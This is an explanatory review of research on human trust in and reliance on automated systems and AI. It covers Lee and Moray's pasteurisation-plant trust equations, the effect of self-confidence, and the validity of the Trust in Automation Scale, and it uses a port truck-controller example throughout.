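# Trust in AI systems: how it forms, how it is measured, and whether showing each network layer's influence improves it

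## What trust, reliance and calibration mean, and what a network layer does

Researchers who study trust in automation want to know when people let a machine act for them, when they step in, and how often they choose well. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the subject to the 1980s, when users of early computer decision aids followed plainly wrong advice and engineers worried about the safety of nuclear power plants. The same questions now arise with neural networks, whose inner workings are much harder to follow than those of an autopilot or a thermostat.

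Suppose an operator at a port supervises a driverless truck from a desk. The truck has a controller, software that repeatedly turns sensor readings into actions. Her screen shows the controller's next steering command, four degrees left. She has a few seconds to accept the command or override it with one of her own, and nobody tells her beforehand which commands are wrong. Some designers would like to give her an interactive display of how much each stage of the neural network behind the command affected the result. Would the display help her make better choices?

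A person can trust an automated system too much or too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review from which most later work takes its definitions, opens with examples of both. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators did the opposite and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

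### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that another agent will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could come to harm. The agent may be a person or a machine. The operator would not need trust if she were certain that the next command was safe, or if a collision could do no harm.

Earlier writers had used "trust" for beliefs, intentions and behaviour as well as attitudes. Lee and See, who define trust as an attitude, separate the four with a sequence borrowed from social psychology. The operator believes that the controller has kept the truck in its lane all week. From this belief she forms an attitude, the feeling that she can leave the steering alone. The attitude inclines her to form an intention to accept the next command, and she then accepts it unless something prevents her. Reliance is what she actually does,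 whether that is accepting a command or leaving the controller in charge.

The trustworthiness of the truck's controller is how well it performs under the conditions of use, regardless of the operator's opinion of it. Suppose a steering command is right if carrying it out keeps the truck safely on its route, and that 99 of every 100 commands are right in dry weather but only 80 of every 100 are right in heavy rain. The controller is then less trustworthy in rain, whether or not the operator has noticed.

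Calibrated trust rises and falls with trustworthiness. If the operator is as comfortable in a downpour as on a dry morning, her trust is too high in the rain, too low in the dry, or both. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely her trust varies with the system's capability. If a drop from 99 right commands to 80 barely changes her trust, its resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely her trust is tied to a particular function or moment. She may have good reason to trust the steering but doubt the brakes, or to trust the steering at noon but not at four o'clock, when the rain starts.

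Lee and See sort the information an operator could base such a judgement on into three kinds: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). A record of last week's steering errors is performance information. A display of layer influence is process information, and the operator still has to work out from it whether a particular command is a good one.

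In most current experiments, appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting right output is under-reliance. The idea goes back to Lee and See, but *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that they give examples of inappropriate reliance without ever defining appropriate reliance. One older proposal described in that paper defines it by overall results. If the automation is right 99 per cent of the time and the person 50 per cent, always relying on the automation is appropriate, even though it is sometimes wrong. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) offer an intermediate definition, under which people should rely on a system where it is more accurate than they are.

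How to resolve the disagreement depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern a person could spot, from systematic ones. If the truck's steering errors were random and the controller steered better than the operator on average, she could do no better than accept every command. If the errors cluster in heavy rain or near reflective containers, she can learn to catch them, and she and the controller together may outperform either alone. A display can help her judge individual commands only if the errors are systematic, or at least leave some visible trace inside the network.

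### Relying without trusting, and trusting without relying

People who trust a system tend to rely on it, but people can also rely on a system they distrust. If the operator is in charge of six trucks at once, she may think poorly of the controller and still accept nearly every command, because she has no time to steer them all by hand. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option available.

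*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same among students. Those interviewed doubted the accuracy of AI tools but used them heavily because they were available late at night and could be used unobserved. The study had eight interviewees, all graduate students in computer science, so it shows that people can rely heavily on tools they doubt but provides little evidence of how common this is.

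The operator may also trust the controller in general but override this one command because she can see on camera a fallen pallet that the sensors have missed. Or she may want the controller to steer but lack the time to engage it, a case Lee and See mention. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a judgement about the case at hand. It also cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task change how much people rely on an AI system without changing how much they trust it.

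*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of their own willingness to rely on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was only 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire that finds higher trust among people who saw a layer display would therefore leave unanswered most of what an employer or a safety regulator wants to know.

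### Three meanings of confidence

"Confidence" has three meanings in this literature, which causes much confusion. The operator's confidence in the controller means her trust in it. Her self-confidence is her belief that she could steer the truck without it. The model's confidence is a number that the software attaches to its output.

Reliance on automation depends on self-confidence as well as trust. Lee and See report that operators with high self-confidence and low trust tend to prefer manual control, while those with the opposite combination tend to prefer the automation. In one study they review, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in a car navigation aid when it made errors than drivers in an unfamiliar city did. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In another study they review, people used automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as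 they did, but they still had more confidence in themselves.

The model's number works differently. The truck's controller outputs an angle and nothing more, so it has no confidence in this sense at all. A controller that chose among "left", "straight" and "right" could attach a probability to each, say 0.8 for "left". The number is calibrated if, over all the commands that carry a probability of 0.8, about 80 per cent turn out to be right. Many models fail this test, often by producing probabilities higher than their accuracy warrants. (Calibrated trust is a property of the operator and a calibrated probability a property of the software, and either can exist without the other.)

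The three also affect one another. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted incomes for 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI system whose confidence they could see, then 40 alone again. During the joint stage, people's self-confidence drifted towards the AI's displayed confidence, and it stayed there after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether each answer was correct weakened the effect. The drift doesn't make people better at the task, so it can turn an accurate sense of their own ability into an inaccurate one. In a test of a layer display that also shows the model's probability, a change in what the operator does may come from the probability alone.

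### Layers and activations in a small controller

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes on a new list. A layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds up the results along with a constant, and in many designs replaces a negative total with zero. The result for a given input is the unit's activation.

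A toy version of the truck's controller shows the whole process. It receives three readings. The truck is 0.5 metres right of its lane's centre, its nose points 2 degrees too far right, and a sensor for obstacles on the left reads 0.5 on a scale from 0 (clear) to 1 (touching). In the calculation below, max(0, …) means "the total, or zero if the total is negative".

- Layer 1, unit A: max(0, 2 × offset + heading) = max(0, 1 + 2) = 3
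- Layer 1, unit B: max(0, 4 × obstacle − 1) = max(0, 2 − 1) = 1
- Layer 2, unit C: max(0, A − B) = max(0, 3 − 1) = 2
- Steering command: 2 × C = 4 degrees left

If there were nothing on the left, B would be 0 and the command would be 6 degrees. If an obstacle were touching the truck, B would be 3, C would be 0, and the truck would go straight. In this toy example, the labels "too far right" for A and "blocked on the left" for B fit. In a real controller, training sets the weights, there can be millions of units, and many of them don't correspond to anything an operator could name.

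A large activation doesn't necessarily mean a large influence. Suppose an engineer multiplies the weights and constants in layer 1 by ten and divides the weights in layer 2 by ten. A becomes 30 and B becomes 10, but C is still 2 and the command is still 4 degrees left. The command also stays the same for every other set of readings, so the truck drives exactly as it did before. But a display that coloured each layer by the size of its activations would show layer 1 ten times brighter.

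Layer influence is how much a layer affects an output, as calculated by a stated method. The method has to be stated because there is no single natural way to divide influence between layers, and different methods may divide it differently. In this controller, everything passes through both layers, and without layer 2 there would be no steering command, so in one sense each layer is responsible for the whole command.

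### Four steps from a display to better decisions

For a display of layer influence to help the operator because of what it shows, four things must hold.

1. The display is true of the network: what it shows matches how the network produced the command.
2. The operator understands it.
3. Her trust changes in the right direction, up where the controller is doing well and down where it is doing badly.
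4. Her decisions improve: she accepts more of the right commands, overrides more of the wrong ones, or both, without losing as much on one side as she gains on the other.

An explanation that passes the first step is faithful. The brightness display above fails, but the operator would have no way of knowing and might well like it. Lee and See review studies in which visitors judged web sites by layout and colour, and one in which pilots followed an aid's advice more blindly once it came with detailed pictures. People can like a display that gives them no true information about the system, so higher trust is not evidence that an explanation passes the first step.

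On the second, Lee and See come close to recommending a layer display. They advise designers to reveal a system's intermediate results, and activations are literally intermediate results. But they add that operators must be able to understand what they see, and they warn that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust. "Layer 1, 60 per cent; layer 2, 40 per cent" would be of little use to someone wondering about a fallen pallet. More information can even do harm. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) cites an experiment in which people who saw more of a model's workings became worse at catching its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in.

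The third step depends on the controller's ability as well as the operator's trust. If she trusts the controller more after seeing the display, that may be good in dry weather but probably isn't in heavy rain. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded from their survey any study that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because without a measure of the system's ability nobody can tell whether the extra trust was deserved. The operator also doesn't have to revise her general opinion of the controller, since trust with high specificity can drop for a single command and recover with the next.

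More accurate trust may not change people's decisions. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Attempts to improve decisions directly have had mixed results. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. They classed the effect of the interventions as positive in seven, negative in five, and absent or not explicit in six.

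In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent of the time) as without them (40.0 per cent), and there was no measurable sign that explanations helped them distinguish right advice from wrong advice.

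Both can be true in the port operator's case. Suppose 80 of 100 commands are right, and she accepts 70 per cent of all commands without being able to tell right from wrong. She accepts 56 right commands and overrides 6 wrong ones, making 62 appropriate decisions. If a display raises her acceptance rate to 80 per cent without helping her tell right from wrong, her score rises to 68, and she accepts 16 wrong commands, up from 14. The display would look like a success in an experiment that reported only the total.

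## How operators came to trust automatic controls in a simulated pasteurisation plant

The port operator's trust in her truck's controller will change as she watches it steer well or badly. Much of what researchers know about such changes goes back to John Lee and Neville Moray, who studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant and published their main results in 1992 and 1994. The plant's automatic controllers were far simpler than a neural network, but its operators faced a similar choice between leaving the automation on and taking over by hand.

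### The plant and its faults

Pasteurisation means heating a liquid such as milk or juice enough to kill harmful microbes. The simulated plant had three automatic controllers. The participants, who were new to the work, could use these or control the plant manually.

A fault was a gap between the setting a participant asked for and the setting the plant delivered. *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that both Lee and Moray reviewed, gives the example of a setting of 14, for which a plant with a 30 per cent fault would deliver 9.8 or 18.2. Lee and Moray used faults that averaged 15, 20, 30 and 35 per cent. Moray later explained that the error had a constant part and a random part, so the value participants saw kept shifting. The constant part matters because a person can learn to compensate for it, for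 example by asking for more than she needs, which is impossible when the error is purely random.

After each trial, participants answered questions such as "Overall, how much do you trust the system?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely), according to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review of trust research for air traffic management. Modern trust scales contain many questions, but people can answer a single question repeatedly without much interruption, and Lee and Moray needed a long series of ratings to see how trust changed.

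Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reported four experiments with the plant. In the first, trust shifted throughout, and both brief and lasting faults went on affecting it for several trials.

### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings by time series analysis, a family of statistical methods for data in which each value may depend on earlier ones. In the form that Raeth and Reising give, with two of the products multiplied out, it reads:

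trust now = 0.570 × trust before − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × fault before + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance before

"Before" means one time step (six minutes) earlier. Performance is what the operator and the automation achieve together, as a percentage of the best possible result. Fault is coded 0 when there is no fault, and from 1 (a 15 per cent fault) to 4 (a 35 per cent fault) when there is one.

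The "fault before" term has a plus sign because it offsets part of the loss of trust carried over from an earlier fault, not because an old fault raises trust. A fault of code 3 lowers trust by 2.22 points at once. In the next step, the first term carries over 57 per cent of that loss, or 1.27 points, and the "fault before" term adds back 0.89, which leaves trust 0.38 points lower than it would have been without the fault.

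Suppose that the plant has been running for a long time at 70 per cent performance without faults. The equation then settles at a trust of 8.0. In step 1 a 30 per cent fault strikes and performance drops to 50. In step 2 the fault is gone and performance is back at 70. (These performance figures are invented, and the entries are rounded.)

| Step | From earlier trust | Fault now | Fault before | Performance now | Performance before | Trust |
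|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.54 | −2.22 | 0 | 3.10 | −0.91 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 0 | 0.89 | 4.34 | −0.65 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 0 | 0 | 4.34 | −0.91 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4.28 | 0 | 0 | 4.34 | −0.91 | 7.7 |

Trust falls by about 3.5 points, 2.2 from the fault itself and 1.2 from the poor performance. About three quarters of the loss comes back in a single step, and each further step closes only 43 per cent of the remaining gap.

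A lasting fault does more harm. If the fault and the poor performance both continue, trust falls from 4.5 to 3.7, then to 3.2, and ends near 2.6. If the operator learns to work around the fault and gets performance back to 70 while the fault is still there, trust stays at about 4.9, well below where it started. Operators trusted the automation less because of the fault itself as well as the poor performance it caused, so recovering performance by hand did not restore their trust.

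### How far the equation reaches

The equation includes past values from only one step back. Moray told Raeth and Reising that he and Lee had tried adding values from two and three steps back, but the fit got no better. Older events still affect trust a little through "trust before", but after five steps only about 6 per cent of an old difference in trust is left.

The equation summarises one experiment, though, and gives odd results outside that experiment's range. At 100 per cent performance with no faults, predicted trust settles at 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. The fault codes are also uneven. Going from code 2 to code 3 adds ten percentage points of error and going from 3 to 4 adds five, yet both steps lower predicted trust by the same amount. To use the equation for fighter pilots, Raeth and Reising had to extend the codes to cover a complete failure. They set code 5 at 100 per cent,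 while Lee advised 45 per cent, and there were no data to show which was right.

The length of the time steps is a further obstacle. Raeth and Reising ran the equation in twelve-second steps and conceded that their results would be more accurate with the six-minute steps used in the original. The port operator has only a few seconds per command, so the coefficients can't be carried over to her, though the general pattern of losing and recovering trust may well apply.

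The equation doesn't reflect the common belief that people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. Each coefficient works equally in both directions, so when a lasting fault ends, trust rises along the same curve it followed when it fell. Raeth and Reising thought this unrealistic for combat and added a limit on recovery that drops as faults and danger accumulate. They based the limit partly on findings by Victor Riley, another researcher on automation use, which gave some indication that trust may never recover completely.

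Other evidence is mixed. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* describes a process control study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which faults cut trust abruptly and fault-free running restored it, much as in Lee and Moray's plant. But the same review reports interviews with four air traffic controllers about proposed new tools, and a typical comment was that a tool would never be trustworthy again once it had failed. The controllers were predicting how they would feel, whereas participants in the simulated plant rated their trust as they worked. The stakes also differ, because trusting a simulated pump again after a fault puts nobody in danger.

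Other properties of a fault matter too, though the equation includes only its size. In a small air traffic simulation that the *Guidelines* review covers, trust was lower after an aid missed a coming conflict between aircraft than after it gave a false alarm, presumably because a miss can have worse consequences. In another study, medical staff lost trust in a diagnostic system only when its errors were large, which is worrying if most errors are small.

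Distrust can also spread from one part of a system to another. Moray and Bonnie Muir, whose doctoral work began this line of research, gave people a simulated pump with a bad display and a control system that worked well. People came to trust the control system less too, but not other, independent pumps of the same kind. If the port's layer display were slow or confusing, the operator might likewise come to trust the controller less even if it steered well.

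### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray found that they could explain when operators switched to manual control only by considering both the operators' trust in the automatic controls and their confidence in doing the job by hand. According to the *Guidelines* review, operators lost trust because of things the system did, and lost self-confidence because of things that happened to the operators themselves, such as accidents.

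Their second equation predicts how much of the work a person leaves to the automation. It has four ingredients:

- how much she left to it one step earlier
- her trust minus her self-confidence
- her individual bias, a fixed leaning towards or away from automation
- a random term for everything else

In Lee's second experiment, a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. These are high figures for a study of human choice. But some of the fit must come from habit, because people who used the automation in one step are likely to use it in the next, whatever they think of it. The percentages therefore don't measure what trust and self-confidence contribute on their own. In the third experiment, the model also described people's behaviour under different faults, and the individual biases matched the participants' general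 attitudes to automation.

Take two port operators, Mira and Tom, who supervise identical trucks. Each rates trust in the controller at 70 out of 100. Mira started last month and rates her own steering at 40. Tom drove trucks for twenty years and rates his at 90. Trust minus self-confidence is 30 for Mira and −20 for Tom. Suppose both have so far left the controller on half the time, and both have a neutral bias of 50. With invented weights of 0.6 for past use, 0.5 for the difference and 0.4 for bias, the share of the next period that each leaves to the controller is:

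- Mira: 0.6 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 65 per cent
- Tom: 0.6 × 50 + 0.5 × (−20) + 0.4 × 50 = 40 per cent

In the next period the shares are 74 and 34 per cent. If nothing else changes, they end up at 87.5 and 25 per cent. A trust questionnaire would have shown no difference between the two.

An employer can't tell from the calculation whether Mira and Tom are choosing well. Suppose the controller completes 90 of 100 manoeuvres safely, while Mira would complete 80 by hand and Tom 95. Mira is then right to prefer the controller, and Tom is right to prefer manual steering. But if Tom's eyesight has worsened and he would now complete only 80, his preference is under-reliance, even though every number in the equation is the same.

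Operators may misjudge their own ability. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes a study by Riley in which people's self-confidence influenced their use of automation but was a poor guide to their actual competence. In a route-planning experiment by de Vries and colleagues, people who did badly by hand were no more likely to use the automation than people who did well. A display that made an operator's trust in the controller perfectly accurate would not correct this error.

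### Later tests of the difference

Patton ran three experiments on people who could turn automation on or off. In the first, participants managed a warehouse while doing a second task. Those who trusted the automation more and had less self-confidence used it more. Making the work harder didn't change how much they used it, but it didn't change their self-confidence either, so the result fits Lee and Moray's account.

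In the second experiment, participants had to pick out hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Their use of the automation was again related to trust minus self-confidence, and this time it also differed between the easiest and hardest levels. Patton had asked about trust and self-confidence only at the end, so she couldn't tell whether they had shifted with the difficulty. The third experiment used the same task and looked at how hard people felt the work was. Both perceived workload and changes in trust minus self-confidence influenced their use of automation.

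The relation has therefore held up in tasks very different from running a pasteurisation plant, though workload seems to matter more than the early studies suggested. It is still only a tendency. Patton cites an experiment published in 2019 by Wiczorek and Meyer, in which people who trusted the automation less than they trusted themselves still did not do everything by hand.

The order in which people learn the task may also affect the difference between trust and self-confidence, although the findings are hard to reconcile. Moray and colleagues found that operators were more self-confident if they had worked manually before using the automation. Other things being equal, this should make trust minus self-confidence smaller for these operators. De Vries and colleagues found it smaller for those who began with the automation. Patton presents the two results as similar, but they conflict unless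 trust also changed. Anyone who compares operators with and without a layer display would do best to give both groups the same training in the same order.

### What a person brings, what the situation adds and what experience teaches

Lee and Moray's two equations mix influences that last for years with others that last for minutes. A systematic review by Hoff and Bashir (2015), also titled *Trust in Automation*, offers a way to separate them using a model with three layers, which are unrelated to the layers of a neural network. Dispositional trust is the trust a person brings to any automated system. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system, either from its reputation or from using it.

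The individual bias in the second equation is close to dispositional trust, since it differs from person to person and, in Lee's third experiment, matched general attitudes to automation. If Mira's bias were 20 instead of 50, her first share would be 53 per cent instead of 65, with the same truck and weather. A display would be unlikely to change this bias in an afternoon, but the bias could distort an experiment if, by chance, more of the people who favour automation saw the display.

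Danger, like workload, is a feature of the situation. The *Guidelines* review reports that after a failure, Riley's participants took longer to switch the automation back on when the risk was high. Raeth and Reising, by contrast, assumed in their model that danger lowers a pilot's self-confidence, which makes the pilot more likely to use the automation. A frightened operator may doubt both the machine and herself, and the equation would then predict little change in her choice, because it depends only on the difference between her trust and her self-confidence.

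Most of the plant results concern learned trust, since participants were new to the system and revised their ratings with every fault and recovery. Muir and Moray concluded that trust in a machine rests first on faith (a belief about its future that goes beyond the evidence), then on dependability, and only later on predictability. But when Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates in a simulated pasteuriser for *Revisiting human-machine trust*, faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. The order of the stages therefore remains uncertain.

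Learned trust also affects where people look. In Lee's fourth experiment, participants checked automation more often when they didn't trust it. Checking a reliable controller less often is sensible up to a point, because it leaves more attention for the rest of the plant. But people who trust a system then have fewer chances to notice that it has got worse. A layer display has the same weakness, because it can warn the port operator of a fault only if she is looking at it, and she will look less often the safer she feels.

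People can learn about an automated system from information as well as from its faults. The *Guidelines* review summarises experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues on identifying targets in combat, in which students did better when they had information about the conditions in which an automated aid was likely to make errors. In a study of naval command systems, explanations of how the system reached its decisions and handled uncertainty helped operators predict when it would be right. Both studies favour the idea behind a layer display, but the information helped because people could use it to judge when to expect errors. A percentage for each layer would have to serve the same purpose and, in Lee and Moray's terms, let the operator see the fault before it shows up in performance.

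Li and colleagues found that people's self-confidence drifts towards the confidence a current AI system displays, whereas in Lee and Moray's plant, operators' self-confidence depended mainly on what happened to them. If a display can change self-confidence directly, it can change trust minus self-confidence, and with it the choice to use the automation, without changing trust. Li and colleagues didn't put people through a sequence of faults and recoveries, so we can't tell from their experiment whether trust in today's AI falls and recovers as it did in the plant. Their finding is still a reason for researchers to ask about self-confidence as well as trust, both before and after people see a display. Suppose Tom sees a confident-looking screen and his self-confidence falls from 90 to 60 while his trust stays at 70. His trust now exceeds his self-confidence, so he will start to leave the truck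 to its controller, and a researcher who had asked him only about trust couldn't explain why.

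## Measuring trust with questionnaires: the Trust in Automation Scale

Participants in Lee and Moray's plant rated their trust by answering a single question after each trial. Most researchers now use questionnaires with several statements, so that misreading one affects the score less. The one they use most often for AI is the Trust in Automation Scale, which some papers call the Trust between People and Automation scale. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000. They started with words connected with trust in machines and sorted them using cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping similar things. The analysis produced two groups, one about trust and one about distrust, from which they drew twelve statements.

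### Twelve statements and one score

People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust, so researchers subtract those ratings from 8 before averaging all twelve. Suppose Mira, the port operator who started last month, fills in the scale at the end of a shift. The statements below are shortened.

| Statement | Mira's answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
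| 1. It is deceptive | 2 | 6 |
| 2. It is underhanded | 1 | 7 |
| 3. I am suspicious of it | 3 | 5 |
| 4. I am wary of it | 5 | 3 |
| 5. It will do harm | 3 | 5 |
| 6. I am confident in it | 5 | 5 |
| 7. It provides security | 4 | 4 |
| 8. It has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| 9. It is dependable | 5 | 5 |
| 10. It is reliable | 6 | 6 |
| 11. I can trust it | 5 | 5 |
| 12. I am familiar with it | 3 | 3 |

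The right-hand column adds up to 58, so her score is 58 ÷ 12, or 4.8.

Reliability is the extent to which a score is free of random error. Researchers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who give a high answer to one statement also give high answers to the others. If answers to all the statements vary by about the same amount, alpha depends only on the number of statements, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

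alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Twelve statements with an average correlation of 0.57 give an alpha of 0.94. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reports the same value for the full scale in two samples of 270 people. In one of its scenarios, scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.19. The typical random error in one person's score is then 1.19 × √(1 − 0.94), or about 0.3 points. Mira's 4.8 could easily reflect a true score anywhere between 4.3 and 5.4, so a score of 5.0 next week would not show that her trust had grown. An average over hundreds of people would be much more precise. Alpha also doesn't account for errors that affect all twelve answers at once, such as those caused by a bad mood.

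A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to, in this case trust. Statement 12 is a problem here. Mira answered 3 because she is new. If she answers 7 in a year and her other answers stay the same, her score will rise from 4.8 to 5.2, although she has only got used to the controller. McGrath and colleagues found that answers to this statement correlated only 0.33 to 0.39 with the rest of the scale, far less than answers to any other statement.

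A questionnaire is sensitive if its scores change when the system's trustworthiness changes. For example, Mira's score should fall if the controller starts making more errors. To test sensitivity, researchers need systems that differ in a known way.

### Scores for good and bad systems

McGrath and colleagues used short written scenarios. In their first study, each of the 270 US participants read about a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or an assistant that recommends phone plans. Half read that the system had performed well and half that it had performed badly. In the bad version of the phone scenario, the user had taken the assistant's top suggestion and was stuck for six months with poor reception and too little data.

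The second study, with another 270 people, varied integrity, meaning whether the system acts fairly and in line with the user's goals. This time the assistant listed plans from paying companies first without telling the user, who ended up with a more expensive plan than necessary. An airline booking app replaced the medical one.

| System | Low performance | High performance | Low integrity | High integrity |
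|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 2.95 | 4.55 | 3.03 | 4.78 |
| Phone plan assistant | 3.38 | 5.03 | 2.83 | 5.09 |
| Medical app | 2.66 | 4.66 | – | – |
| Airline booking app | – | – | 3.18 | 4.83 |

These are large differences, between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations. But the scenarios also differed greatly, and even an insensitive scale would detect the loss of trust when readers learn that an assistant has left someone with six months of bad reception. McGrath and colleagues didn't test whether the scale would detect the effect of something subtler, such as the port controller's drop in accuracy in heavy rain, noticed gradually over a shift.

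They also compared the scores with other measures that should be related to trust. People with a general tendency to trust machines gave higher scores, but in the first study this held only when the system had performed well. A description of bad performance seems to have outweighed that tendency. A general tendency to trust other people had little connection with the scores, so people who readily trust others may not trust AI.

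Participants then rated statements about their intentions, such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". In the first study, their age, gender, education, general tendencies to trust and the version they had read together explained 35 to 64 per cent of the variance in these intentions. Adding the trust score raised this to between 73 and 88 per cent. The second study gave a similar result.

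This does not show that the scale predicts reliance, because "I can trust the system" and "I would follow its recommendation" mean nearly the same thing, and people rated both within minutes, with nothing at stake. McGrath and colleagues call for tests with real use because intentions can differ from behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, ratings of willingness to rely matched behaviour only loosely. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of ways to test whether people use AI competently, treats the scale as a measure of beliefs, which gives no direct evidence that a person can do a task correctly.

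### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Subtracting the distrust answers from 8 makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues had good reason to think it was, because the two correlated at about −0.95 in their data. Later researchers have found a weaker relation.

The largest test is Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues' *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025). Its 1,485 participants each watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. For each participant, one system worked well and the other failed. The failing car approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Average trust in the car was 4.10 among participants who saw it drive well and 2.06 among those who saw it fail, while average distrust was 2.90 and 4.95 respectively. The chatbot's results were similar.

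*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same experiment, also covered the Trust Scale for the AI Context. Robert Hoffman and colleagues compiled its eight statements from older questionnaires, including Jian's. People rate each statement from 1 to 5, and only one statement is negative.

Both teams used factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying quantities are needed to explain why some answers are correlated. Two common measures of how well a factor model fits the data are the RMSEA, which should be below 0.06, and the CFI, which should be at least 0.95.

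| Data and scale | Model | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath, Trust in Automation Scale | trust and distrust separate | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| Scharowski, Trust in Automation Scale | one dimension | 0.157 | 0.887 |
| Scharowski, Trust in Automation Scale | trust and distrust separate | 0.103 | 0.952 |
| Scharowski, Trust Scale for the AI Context | one dimension | 0.073 | 0.986 |

A two-dimension model fits Jian's scale much better than a one-dimension model, but its RMSEA still misses the target in both data sets. In the 2024 account, Scharowski and colleagues tried removing statements 4 and 12, which hardly improved the fit, and in the published version they kept all twelve. The newer scale fits better but has no separate score for distrust. Its scores correlate 0.93 with Jian's trust statements, so a researcher who wants to measure only trust loses little by using it.

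Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against using a single average. They recommend one score for statements 1 to 5 and another for 6 to 12, which gives Mira a distrust score of 2.8 and a trust score of 4.6. McGrath and colleagues think a single average is acceptable because alpha is so high. Scharowski and colleagues have the better argument on this point, because a scale made of two related parts can also have a high alpha.

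A single average can also hide important differences. A new operator might answer 3 to every trust statement and 2 to every distrust statement because she has seen too little of the truck to have a strong view. A more experienced colleague who trusts the steering but has learned to fear the brakes might answer 5 to every trust statement and average 4.8 on the distrust statements. Both score 4.25, but the new operator needs more experience with the truck, while her colleague may already have a fairly accurate picture of it.

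It is less clear that trust and distrust are separate attitudes in people's minds. The five distrust statements are all worded negatively and the seven trust statements positively, so the second dimension may come from the wording, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. For example, some people may hesitate to call any machine "deceptive", however little they trust it.

Scharowski and colleagues have a partial answer. Trust correlated at 0.40 with positive feelings about the video. If distrust were merely the reverse of trust, its correlation should have been about −0.40, but it was −0.14. However, the questionnaire about feelings also has a positive and a negative half, so the way people respond to pleasant and unpleasant words could produce some of this pattern. According to the 2024 account, the experiment can't settle the question. A better test would include distrust statements in positive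 words and trust statements in negative ones.

### Three statements in the middle of a task

The full scale's twelve statements are too many for a busy operator to answer during a task. McGrath and colleagues point out that answering them interrupts people's work with an AI system and may change how they behave, so researchers usually give the scale at the end. A single score at the end of Mira's shift would not show the drop in trust after a steering error at noon and the recovery by two o'clock, which are the kind of changes Lee and Moray's equation describes.

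They therefore picked three statements that did especially well in their first two studies, about being confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it (numbers 6, 10 and 11). The short form's score is the average of the three, which for Mira is (5 + 6 + 5) ÷ 3, or 5.3.

In two further studies, 182 and 180 people read the phone plan scenarios and filled in either the long or the short form.

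| Scenario | Long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Low performance | 3.45 | 2.66 |
| High performance | 5.05 | 5.22 |
| Low integrity | 3.19 | 2.92 |
| High integrity | 4.79 | 5.30 |

The short form separated good systems from bad ones at least as well as the long one, including on integrity, which none of its statements mentions. Its alpha was 0.97, which by the formula above requires an average correlation of about 0.92 among its three statements. People therefore treat them as nearly the same statement, which makes the short form consistent but narrow in what it measures.

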